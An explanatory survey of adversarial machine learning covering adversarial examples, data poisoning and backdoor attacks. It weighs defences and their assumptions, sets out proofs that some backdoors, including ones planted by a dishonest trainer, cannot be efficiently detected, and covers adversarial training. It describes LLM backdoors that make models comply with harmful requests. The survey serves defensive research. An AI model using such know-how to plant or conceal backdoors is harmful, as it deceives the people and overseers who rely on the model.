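# Why defences against adversarial machine learning are hard to deploy: prior knowledge, clean data and lost accuracy

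## Three kinds of attack and how defences are measured

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. These attacks exploit the way the systems learn from data, so an attacker can make a system fail without tampering with its servers or software, for example by showing it a carefully altered picture or adding bad examples to its training data. Terminology varies across the field. The closest thing to a standard is the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In November, NIST (2026) announced a draft successor that concentrates on attacks on AI agents. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, so the March 2025 edition is still the latest final one.

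Much of the research concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. A developer starts with a training set, such as photographs of road signs, each labelled with the name of the sign. A training algorithm adjusts the model's many parameters step by step to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the model's answers depart from the labels. The developer then tries the model on a test set, which consists of labelled examples not used in training. If the model scores well enough, it goes into use on new, unlabelled inputs. An attacker can interfere with the training or with the inputs the model receives afterwards.

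### Adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. The attack doesn't change the model. Researchers have made a sign-reading classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of attack evasion. They trace adversarial examples against spam filters back to 2004, when the filters used simple linear models, and later work found that neural networks were easy to fool too. What counts as a small alteration depends on the medium. An altered photograph should look the same to a person, and an altered sentence should keep its meaning. Altered malware must still work, which rules out many changes that would be acceptable in a photograph.

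Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Some attacks aim to make the model worse in general. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, researchers wrote spam full of words that are common in honest mail. A filter trained on those messages learned to treat the words as signs of spam and began to block mail that people wanted. Routine monitoring can detect this kind of damage because overall accuracy falls. Targeted poisoning aims to cause a specific error instead. For example, a poisoned filter might let through messages from one fraudulent company but handle all other mail correctly. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so routine monitoring helps little, and Vassilev and colleagues describe these attacks as "notoriously challenging to defend against".

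A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so the usual test on held-out data does not reveal the backdoor. BadNets, the first published backdoor attack (2017), added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker had chosen. The trained model then put any image with the patch into that class.

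Triggers have since become harder to spot. A visible trigger can be a patch or an everyday object; one group poisoned face-recognition systems so that sunglasses or earrings set off the error. A hidden trigger may be a faint pattern that covers the whole image, and some hidden triggers change from one input to the next, so there is no fixed pattern to search for. In clean-label attacks, the altered training examples keep their correct labels, so a person who checks the labels finds no mistakes. These attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but the scenario is realistic. For example, anyone can submit files to the services that collect malware samples, while antivirus software labels them.

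Attacks using glasses illustrate the difference between adversarial examples and backdoors. In an early adversarial-example attack on face recognition, researchers printed eyeglass frames with a pattern that made the system miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. Nobody had tampered with the system, so the researchers had to find a pattern that would fool it. With a backdoor, ordinary sunglasses are enough, because the model has already learned during training how to respond to them.

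### What each side knows

Whether a defence works depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and of what the defender knows and can do. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish several attacker capabilities, including control over part of the training data, control over the labels, the ability to alter inputs once the model is in use, and the mere ability to query the model.

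Researchers also sort attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's architecture and the data used to train it. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers assume it mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the answers, as any customer of an online service can. Such attacks can still succeed. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and that an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge of the system. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

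The defender's half of the threat model gets too little attention. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, applies the terms white-box and black-box to defenders as well as attackers. A company that has a closed model fine-tuned through an online service is close to a black-box defender, because it can use the resulting model but cannot inspect it.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which proposes a way to remove backdoors from large language models, is an example of a paper that fully states its assumptions about the defender. In one case, the defender trains the model and has access to the training data, into which the attacker has injected poisoned examples. In the other, the defender receives a finished model from the attacker and has access to its parameters. Both cases assume that the defender knows the backdoor's task, such as making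 the model comply with requests it should refuse. Someone who has just downloaded a model from a stranger may not know what a backdoor in it would do.

### Where a defence sits

What a defender can know depends a good deal on when the defence acts. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) and *TimeGuard* (2026) both sort backdoor defences into four stages, which also fit defences against adversarial examples reasonably well.

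Before training, the defender can clean the data. An early method for spam filters adds each example to the training set in turn and throws it out if the model's accuracy drops. Other methods group the examples by how a model represents them internally and look for a cluster that differs from the rest. Researchers call these "pre-training" defences, which can be confusing because developers of language models use the same word for the first phase of training.

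During training, the defender can limit the influence of bad examples. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a widely used method from 2021, uses the loss to pick out examples that look poisoned and then makes the model unlearn them. The main defence against adversarial examples, adversarial training, is also applied at this stage. The training algorithm keeps generating adversarial examples against the model and adds them to the training data with their correct labels.

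After training, the defender can examine and repair the finished model. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that reliably pushes inputs into one class, on the theory that such a pattern is probably the trigger for a backdoor. If it finds one, the defender can prune parts of the network or train it further.

Once the model is in use, the defender screens its inputs. One approach alters each input in several ways and compares the model's predictions. The predictions tend to vary for an ordinary picture, but a trigger tends to keep them the same, so unusually consistent predictions are a warning sign.

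Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed act after training, a group in which they include screening while the model is in use. Another 33% act during training, and few act before it. They would like a better balance, since a defender who waits until training is over has to assume that the attack has already succeeded. But many defenders have no choice, such as those who download a finished model and never had the training data to clean.

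### Four measures and a thousand road signs

Four numbers recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the worst alteration that the threat model allows. Write $f$ for the model, $x_i$ for one of $n$ test inputs, $y_i$ for its correct label and $\Delta$ for the set of permitted alterations. Then

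$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i\}$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \text{ for every } \delta \in \Delta\}$$

Leaving the input unchanged counts as a permitted alteration, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is also much harder to measure, because nobody can try every $\delta$. Testing with any particular attack gives only an upper bound, because a better attack may find errors that the test missed.

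The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. For a backdoor, it is how often inputs containing the trigger set off the hidden behaviour. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added, so it measures the strength of the attack rather than the quality of the defence. Rates of 1% and 5% are the most common in the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, and their own experiments used rates from 0.5% to 20%. Clean-label attacks cannot always reach such high rates. CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images, has 100 classes, so an attacker who poisons every image in one class has altered only 1% of the data.

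An example shows how these numbers can be misleading. Suppose a road-sign classifier has a backdoor that makes it read any sign with a yellow sticker as "speed limit 80". A tester has 1,000 photographs of ten kinds of sign, 100 of each, and none shows a speed limit of 80. The tester runs them all through the model twice, first unaltered and then with the sticker added.

| Model | Signs read correctly, no sticker | Signs read as "speed limit 80", with sticker |
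|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 950 | 980 |
| After the defence | 600 | 20 |
| A model that always answers "stop" | 100 | 0 |

The defence cuts the attack success rate from 98% to 2%, but it also cuts clean accuracy from 95% to 60%, which is too low for a sign reader in a car. The model in the last row answers "stop" to everything, so it has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Clean accuracy alone is no better a guide, since the model with the working backdoor has the highest clean accuracy in the table.

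Even together, the two numbers don't show how many stickered signs the model reads correctly after the defence. The attack success rate shows only that 980 of them are no longer read as "speed limit 80". A model that misreads 400 plain signs will presumably misread many stickered ones too.

Real defences fail in the same ways. Abad and colleagues tested a clean-label attack called Narcissus on CIFAR-100 and found that the defences AIBD and Metasift kept attack success low only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace left attack success at 22% and clean accuracy at 53%. Spectral Signatures, one of the oldest backdoor defences, often preserved clean accuracy but left the backdoor active. Results can also change with the dataset. On ImageNet-1K, a far larger image collection, Metasift was the only effective defence, with attack success at or below 1% and clean accuracy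 between roughly 66% and 80%.

In the review, about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences were reported with an attack success rate, but only 48% and 39% were reported with clean accuracy. Part of this wide gap may be justified, because a defence that only flags suspicious inputs has more reason to report false alarms than accuracy.

### Tests and proofs

Most defences are judged by tests in which researchers attack the defended model and report how it held up. The results cover only the attacks they tried. Vassilev and colleagues recount how Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how Florian Tramèr and co-workers later got around thirteen defences with attacks adapted to each one. The obvious remedy is to test defences against an adaptive attacker. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction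 that researchers almost never do this for backdoor defences, but their own count finds that about 58% of defences consider an adaptive attacker. The count is the better guide, although considering such an attacker does not guarantee that the attack tested was strong.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. Randomised smoothing, the best-known example, classifies many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, no alteration below a certain size can change it. Certified defences against poisoning also often rely on a vote. The defender splits the training data into separate parts and trains a model on each, so a single poisoned example can change only one vote.

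Such a proof covers all attacks within its stated limit, including those nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot guarantee. It does not cover attacks that exceed the limit, and randomised smoothing typically certifies only some of the test inputs. The share of inputs certified as correct is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while testing gives an upper bound, and the gap between the two can be large.

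Critics complain that defences of both sorts require the defender to know or have too much in advance. A proof has to assume a limit on the attack, many tested methods assume a certain kind of trigger, and Abad and colleagues say defenders are typically assumed to have a set of trusted, clean examples. Critics also complain that defences make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, slow it down or block harmless inputs, whether or not anyone ever attacks it.

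## What it means to know an attack in advance, and why some assumption is unavoidable

The complaint that defences require too much prior knowledge is hard to judge without a definition of the term. Prior knowledge is any assumption about the attack that is built into a defence in advance, even if nobody has written it down. For example, anyone who uses a detector that finds only small square triggers is assuming that the trigger will be small and square.

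Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, make this idea exact for one task, deciding whether someone has put a backdoor into a model through its training data. Write $P_0$ for the distribution of clean training examples and $P_b$ for the distribution of the attacker's examples. Let $R$ be the probability that a detector $g$ gives the wrong answer when clean and attacked cases are equally common. The detector has error at most $\alpha$ if

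$$R(g; P_0, P_b) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every pair } (P_0, P_b) \in \mathcal{P}$$

The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the combinations of data and attack that the defender considers possible. A defender who knows nothing has to include every combination. Each assumption removes some combinations, and the detector may fail on any of the removed ones.

Assumptions about the attack concern its goal, its form, its size or its presence.

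| What the defender assumes to know | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | The backdoor makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests |
| Form | The trigger is a small patch in a fixed place |
| Size or amount | At most 1% of the training data is poisoned |
| Presence | The model does contain a backdoor |

The easiest assumption to overlook is that an attack is present. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all researchers test their defences only on backdoored models and don't report how often a defence wrongly flags a clean one. A company that has downloaded fifty models, most of them probably harmless, needs to know that false-alarm rate.

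A defender's resources, which include clean data, access to the model's parameters and control over training, differ from its prior knowledge of the attack. The defender keeps its resources when the attacker changes, but its prior knowledge may no longer hold. For example, a company facing a new attacker can still read its model's parameters, but the trigger may no longer be a small patch. Clean data fit this distinction less neatly, because a different attacker may have tampered with them.

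A defence's settings can also depend on knowledge of an attack. Many detectors compute a score for each input and flag those that pass a threshold. Designers don't need to know anything about attacks if they set the threshold using only clean inputs, for example to allow 5% false alarms. But if they choose the threshold that worked best against BadNets, the detector relies on the next attack resembling BadNets, even though triggers don't appear in the detector's description.

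### Three defences with modest requirements

Some recent defences assume much less than usual. The method in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, for example, needs no knowledge of the trigger. The defender trains a second backdoor into the language model, using a trigger they choose, and then trains the model to respond properly when that trigger appears. Removing this dummy backdoor tends to remove the unknown one too, probably because the two work in similar ways inside the network. The researchers compared the directions in which triggers shift the model's internal activations, on a scale where 1 means identical. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different types scored 0.6 to 0.8.

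The defender still has to know the backdoor's goal, and the researchers tested what happens when the defender guesses wrong. In their tests, the unknown backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, while the dummy backdoor either had the same goal or made the model insult the user.

| Model | Attack success, dummy with the same goal | Attack success, dummy with a different goal |
|---|---|---|
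| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% before, 1% after | 80% before, 62% after |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% before, 2% after | 83% before, 48% after |
| Mistral-7B | 81% before, 1% after | 83% before, 84% after |

So the defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but must still know the goal. This is a serious limit for language models, because nobody can list all the ways they might misbehave. The researchers suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different goals, which would take more computing and might make the model worse. They did not test the method against an adaptive attacker.

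*ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor detector for image classifiers and includes "No prior attack knowledge" in its threat model. The defender sends a set of queries to a suspect model and examines the class probabilities it returns. To learn what a backdoored model's outputs look like, the defender first trains many models, some clean and some with backdoors. For the smaller image collections, this took 256 clean and 256 backdoored models for each of three network designs, or 1,536 models in all.

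The detector therefore learns about backdoors from examples that the defender made, using random pixel patterns of varying size and transparency as triggers. These examples give it loose knowledge of the trigger's form, which carries over to some other attacks. Against an attack that lays faint stripes over the whole image, the detector reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.97 on models that read handwritten digits. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

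Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the defender knows what sort of data the suspect model was trained on. When they trained the detector on ten classes of ImageNet photographs and tested it on models for ten other classes, its AUC against BadNets fell by 0.06 to 0.11 on all five network designs that were absent from its training. This assumption is less strict than the one about the goal, because violating it weakens the detector but doesn't make it useless. But the new classes were still everyday photographs, and a model trained on X-rays would be a harder test.

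*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for speech models, and the label is the only model output it needs. For each recording, it queries the model 26 more times with altered versions. In 15 queries it mixes in other people's speech, which should often change the label of an ordinary recording. In the other 11 it alters the sound with effects such as noise and echo, which should usually leave the label unchanged. Some triggers are strong enough to keep the label the same despite the mixing, while others stop working when a little echo is added. The detector learns the normal pattern from harmless recordings and flags departures from it. Its average AUC across seven attacks was 0.98.

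The method needs harmless recordings and assumes that every trigger reacts oddly to at least one kind of change, although Wang and colleagues list it as free of assumptions about the trigger. In their experiments, which test worked better depended on the trigger. Against a backdoor triggered by an emotional tone of voice, the mixing test alone had an AUC of 0.57, while the sound changes alone reached 0.94. With a plain sine tone as the trigger, mixing did better. Using both tests weakens the assumption about the trigger's form but doesn't remove it, because a trigger that behaved like ordinary speech under both would escape detection. Wang and colleagues think such a trigger would be hard to make, but they leave that question to future work. The idea for the sound changes also drew on two published attacks, one of which is among the seven in the evaluation.

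SCALE-UP, an older detector in the same comparison, relied on an assumption about the model, not the attacker. It was designed for images, and it amplifies an input and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. On speech it did no better than chance, because the speech models first adjusted every recording to a standard volume, which cancelled the amplification. On a speech system without that adjustment, its AUC was above 0.98.

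### Why a trigger can pass for a natural feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that every backdoor defence has to make some assumption of this sort. The argument concerns a defender who wants to find the poisoned examples in a training set. It can be laid out in five steps.

1. A trigger is a pattern that pushes the model towards one class wherever it appears.
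2. Ordinary data contain patterns that do the same thing.
3. An attacker can choose a trigger that could just as well have been in the data naturally.
4. The same training set could then have come about with or without an attacker, and a procedure that examines only the training set must give the same answer in both cases.
5. Detection therefore needs an assumption about what clean data look like or about what attackers do.

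Suppose a training set of 1,000 animal photographs includes 100 of cats. Twenty of the cats wear red hats, and no other animal does. The owners may have dressed them up, or an attacker may have pasted the hats in so that any animal in a red hat would later pass for a cat. The files are the same either way, so more computing power won't help a defender tell which happened. Deleting the twenty photographs loses good data if the owners added the hats, and keeping them leaves a backdoor in place if an attacker did.

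There is good evidence that natural triggers exist. Khaddaj and colleagues show that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which deer antlers did the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor in models that nobody had attacked. There is less evidence that attackers can imitate natural triggers convincingly. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Hats then pushed the trained model towards predicting "cat", but the researchers call the pictures only somewhat realistic and suggest that better editing would help. Still, the argument requires only that such an attack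 be possible, and it clearly is.

A model that takes a dog in a hat for a cat is faulty no matter who put the hats there, and training it on photographs of dogs in hats would fix it. But this fix relies on the defender knowing that hats shouldn't matter, which is an assumption about the data instead of the attack.

Statisticians have long had methods for cleaning contaminated data, but those with guarantees usually start from a strong description of the clean data, for instance that they follow a bell curve. Nobody has such a description for photographs, so backdoor defences rely on other assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues find that some defences depend on poisoned examples forming a separate cluster inside the model, but attackers have learned to avoid this. Others assume that poisoned examples don't improve the model's accuracy on clean ones, which is untrue of well-made clean-label attacks.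 Certified defences that use voting depend on the important features being common enough for a model to learn from part of the data, but many useful features appear in only a few examples.

### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues then look for an assumption that an attacker can't break without spoiling the attack. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature $\phi$ is anything that an example either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average score for the labelled class on examples with the feature, after training on exactly $k$ other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such example:

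$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Suppose that going from ten to eleven training pictures with a red square raises the score on such pictures from 0.30 to 0.34, while one more picture with grass in it raises the score on grassy pictures from 0.800 to 0.801. The red square has a strength of 0.04 and grass has a strength of 0.001. The formal assumption is that if $p$ training examples contain the trigger $\phi_p$, then

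$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \ge s_\phi(\alpha p) + \delta$$

for every other feature $\phi$ that also appears in $p$ examples. Here $\delta$ is a positive margin, and $\alpha$ (no longer an error rate) is the share of the training set used in each trial run.

To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They searched for groups of examples that raise one another's scores and deleted the 10% of the training set that looked most suspicious. In one test, the attack had cut accuracy on images with the trigger to 20%. Deleting the suspicious examples and retraining raised that accuracy to 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 87% to 85%.

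The assumption failed in one of the eight experiments, in which 5% of the images were poisoned. A random half of the training set still contained well over a thousand images with the trigger, so the models had already learned it. One more image made no difference, and the measured strength of the backdoor was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by training on random 30% samples. They found the cause by measuring the backdoor's strength, which they could do because they knew which images they had poisoned. They also deleted 20% of the data instead of 10%, since this attack had more poisoned images. A real defender wouldn't know to make either change, because they wouldn't know which images were poisoned or how many there were.

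The failure shows a gap in the argument for the assumption. If an attack works, the score on triggered images must climb from low to high as their number grows, so it must climb steeply somewhere, but not necessarily at the number the defender tests. The trigger also need not be stronger than every natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where one more photograph quickly improves accuracy. If such a breed outranks the trigger, the method will delete the dog photographs. The procedure also assumes that an attack has happened, because it deletes its quota of examples even when there has been none.

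### Knowing the clean data perfectly

Pichler and colleagues prove that even a perfect description of clean photographs, which nobody has, would not be enough. They give the detector the training set and exact knowledge of $P_0$, and they require the attacker's distribution to differ from $P_0$ almost completely. Even so, if the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector does no better than a coin toss on some combination of data and attack.

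For example, suppose clean examples are spread evenly over a huge number of possible images, and the attacker draws only from a secret thousandth of them. Each poisoned image is then ordinary on its own. The only clue is that images from the secret thousandth turn up too often, which the defender can't notice until images begin to repeat.

When the number of possible examples is finite, detection needs a training set that grows roughly with the square root of that number. For an error of 10%, the minimum is about $10^{3697}$ examples for images the size of those in CIFAR-10, at least $10^5$ for a small medical table on heart disease, and about ten for Iris, a tiny table of flower measurements. The bound doesn't depend on how many extra clean examples the defender has, so clean data can't make up for knowing nothing about the attack.

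This result is easy to overstate because it describes the worst case. It counts every possible image, including a vast number that are just static, and covers attacks that no one has seen in practice. Detection becomes possible if the defender knows that poisoned examples never look like clean ones. Pichler and colleagues call designing a universal detector "an exercise in futility", but they accept that detectors work in particular settings.

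Some poisoning has no trigger to look for. In subpopulation poisoning, the attacker makes the model wrong about a naturally occurring group, such as loan applicants from one town. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2021) proves that under certain assumptions no defence can stop this. The main assumption is that the model's answer for a group depends only on the training examples from that group. Suppose 40 records from the town show repaid loans and 40 otherwise similar records show defaults. If someone forged one of the two sets, the defender can't tell which from the records, and 40 forgeries may be a tiny part of the whole dataset. In real models, training examples from one group also affect the answers for others, which can help, but only if the groups are alike. Otherwise the defender needs outside information, such as the bank's own payment records.

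### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Someone who buys a finished model has a different problem, because the attacker may have controlled the training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank may have no way to detect this backdoor.

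They call a backdoor undetectable if no program running in polynomial time can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing. If the bank can only query the classifier, the firm can plant such a backdoor in any classifier, and the bank can't find any input on which the backdoored version differs from the original. This requires a secure digital signature scheme, which exists as long as some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

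If the bank also has the parameters and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple networks. The firm runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For a method called random Fourier features, the proof assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, which follows if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. For networks with one hidden layer of standard units, it assumes that nobody can efficiently solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of random data.

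These results are narrower than is often assumed. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof for a bank with full access to the model requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models don't have. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The proofs also concern a dishonest trainer, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data alone would probably be detectable.

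Later work has removed some of the limits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks and transformers, which are in common use. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger form of undetectability for deep networks, in which even a tester with unlimited computing power and every parameter could do only slightly better than guessing. The theorem requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. The backdoor is also unusual in that it lets the trainer find different inputs to which the network gives almost the same output.

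Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but no efficient program can find them without the trainer's secret. A tester with unlimited computing power could find a pair by brute force but still wouldn't know whether anyone had planted it. This is the same problem as with the cats in hats, but in the network's parameters.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

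A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested a defence, similar to randomised smoothing, that adds noise which can cancel the effect of a small malicious change. But the defender has to know a limit on the size of that change, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, rely instead on knowing a rule that the correct answers follow. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function $f$ with $f(0)=0$, so that $f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$ for any $r$. A user who distrusts the input $x$ can pick $r$ at random, run the model on $x+r$ and $r$, and subtract the second output from the first. The attacker prepared $x$ but could not prepare the random points, so a backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely interfere. The user needs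 no access to the model's parameters. The paper proves guarantees for answers that closely follow linear or polynomial rules, among others. The method can work even when the backdoor is undetectable, but nobody knows a comparable rule for telling cats from dogs in photographs.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognise a backdoor trigger as it arrives. In their game, the attacker changes a function's behaviour on one input, the trigger, and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. The attacker's strategy has to work for a trigger chosen at random. A defender with unlimited computing power can then succeed whenever the function comes from a class simple enough to learn from a moderate number of examples. A defender with limited computing power can still succeed for every class that a program can learn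 efficiently, but not for programs in general, if cryptographers are right that code can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can work out how it does its job. The positive results depend on the trigger being random, which is an assumption about the attack's form.

A defender who controls training can sometimes do without knowing the attack in advance. A bank could block backdoors that depend on tampered randomness by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring the firm that trains its model to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on them. Goldwasser and colleagues caution that such proofs require far more computing from the firm than training does. The proofs also suit a firm that only rents out computers better than one the bank hired for its expertise.

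### Which assumptions are forced

A guaranteed detector for poisoned data requires assumptions that restrict the possible data or the possible attacks. The theorems don't show which assumptions to choose, so the particular ones in published defences need separate justification.

Any defence has to assume some limit on how much an attacker can change. An attacker who controls every training example can teach the model anything. An attacker who can change an input without limit could replace a picture of a stop sign with a real picture of a speed-limit sign, and "speed limit" would then be the right answer. But the designer of the defence chooses the exact limit, such as 1% of the training data.

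Knowing the trigger's exact form is helpful but mostly unnecessary. The dummy-backdoor method worked on inserted words, writing styles and sentence structures without the defender specifying which to expect, and Wang and colleagues covered seven kinds of audio trigger with one pair of tests. Researchers also assume for convenience that an attack is present, and could drop that assumption with little extra work by also testing on clean models and reporting the false alarms. Whether a defender needs to know the attacker's goal depends on the system. If a classifier has ten classes, a defender can check all ten possible targets. For language models, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* reports that existing removal methods typically also assume a particular goal, though no theorem described here shows that they must.

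An assumption is better if breaking it makes the attack harder or less effective. An attacker can easily swap a small patch for a hat, so a defence that relies on small patches is fragile. The strongest-feature assumption is better, because a trigger too weak to stand out is usually too weak to work. Yet in the experiments of Khaddaj and colleagues, the attack that broke this assumption was one of the most effective of the eight, and the attacker only had to poison more images.

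## Knowing how an input may be altered

Defences against adversarial examples usually assume a limit on how far an attacker can change an input. In adversarial training, the main defence, this limit is part of the training procedure, so the defender has to choose it before training starts.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the loss $L$ small on average over examples $x$ with labels $y$. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after the worst permitted alteration $\delta$:

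$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the defender's. The training algorithm works on them in turn:

1. It takes a batch of training examples.
2. For each example, it searches the permitted alterations for the one that raises the current model's loss the most.
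3. It adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered examples, which keep their correct labels.
4. It starts again with the adjusted model, which has different weak points.

If the loss is small for every permitted alteration, none of them can fool the model. But the search in step 2 may miss the worst one, so good results in training don't prove that the model is robust. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust the search. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and for any one image it nearly always ended at a similar loss. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best models still classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The method lowers clean accuracy and requires more computation. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) estimates that training with the usual ten search steps takes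 about ten times as much computation.

The condition $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$ expresses the defender's prior knowledge of how an input may be altered. The defender must choose a norm, which measures the size of the alteration $\delta$, and a maximum size $\varepsilon$. Three norms are common.

| Norm | What it measures | What counts as small |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | The largest change to any one value | Faint noise over the whole image |
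| $\ell_2$ | The square root of the sum of squared changes | Moderate changes to some of the pixels |
| $\ell_1$ | The sum of the sizes of all changes | Strong changes to a few pixels |

A typical choice is $\ell_\infty$ with $\varepsilon = 4/255$, which lets each colour value change by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. Mądry and colleagues also used $\ell_\infty$, but they wanted later research to find better measures of whether two images look alike. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees hardly matters to a person, but it changes many pixels by large amounts, so it is a large alteration under all three norms.

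### Alterations that nobody trained for

Real attackers aren't limited to the alterations a defender has chosen to train against. Online advertisers, for example, have altered the pixels of their advertisements to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of advertisements. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) use this case in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* to argue that researchers should test defences on alterations absent from training.

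They trained 48 models against eight kinds of alteration, using 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. Models trained on $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ alterations then faced six other kinds: $\ell_1$ changes, warping, simulated fog, simulated snow, changes made inside the JPEG compression format, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. Some of these are harder to resist than others, so the researchers scored each model against what a well-informed defender could have achieved. For an alteration $A$ tested at six sizes $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$, the score is

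$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_k \text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_k \text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Here Acc is the model's accuracy under the alteration, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against $A$ itself achieved. A score of 100 means the model was as accurate as if the defender had known the attack in advance.

| Size of $\ell_\infty$ alterations in training | Clean accuracy | Score against $\ell_\infty$ | Average score, six unforeseen kinds |
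|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 step | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 steps | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 steps | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 steps | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 steps | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against $\ell_\infty$ gave some protection against the other kinds of attack, tripling the average score from 14 to 42. Kang and colleagues describe the robustness of current defences to unforeseen attacks as "little", which understates that gain. But beyond 8 steps, more training against $\ell_\infty$ made the models worse at everything else. A defender who tested only with $\ell_\infty$ would have picked the model trained at 16 steps and missed the loss.

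Choosing a different norm helped more than training harder. The best model trained on $\ell_2$ alterations averaged 50.7 on unforeseen kinds of alteration. Training on $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ together took twice as much computation and reached 50.9.

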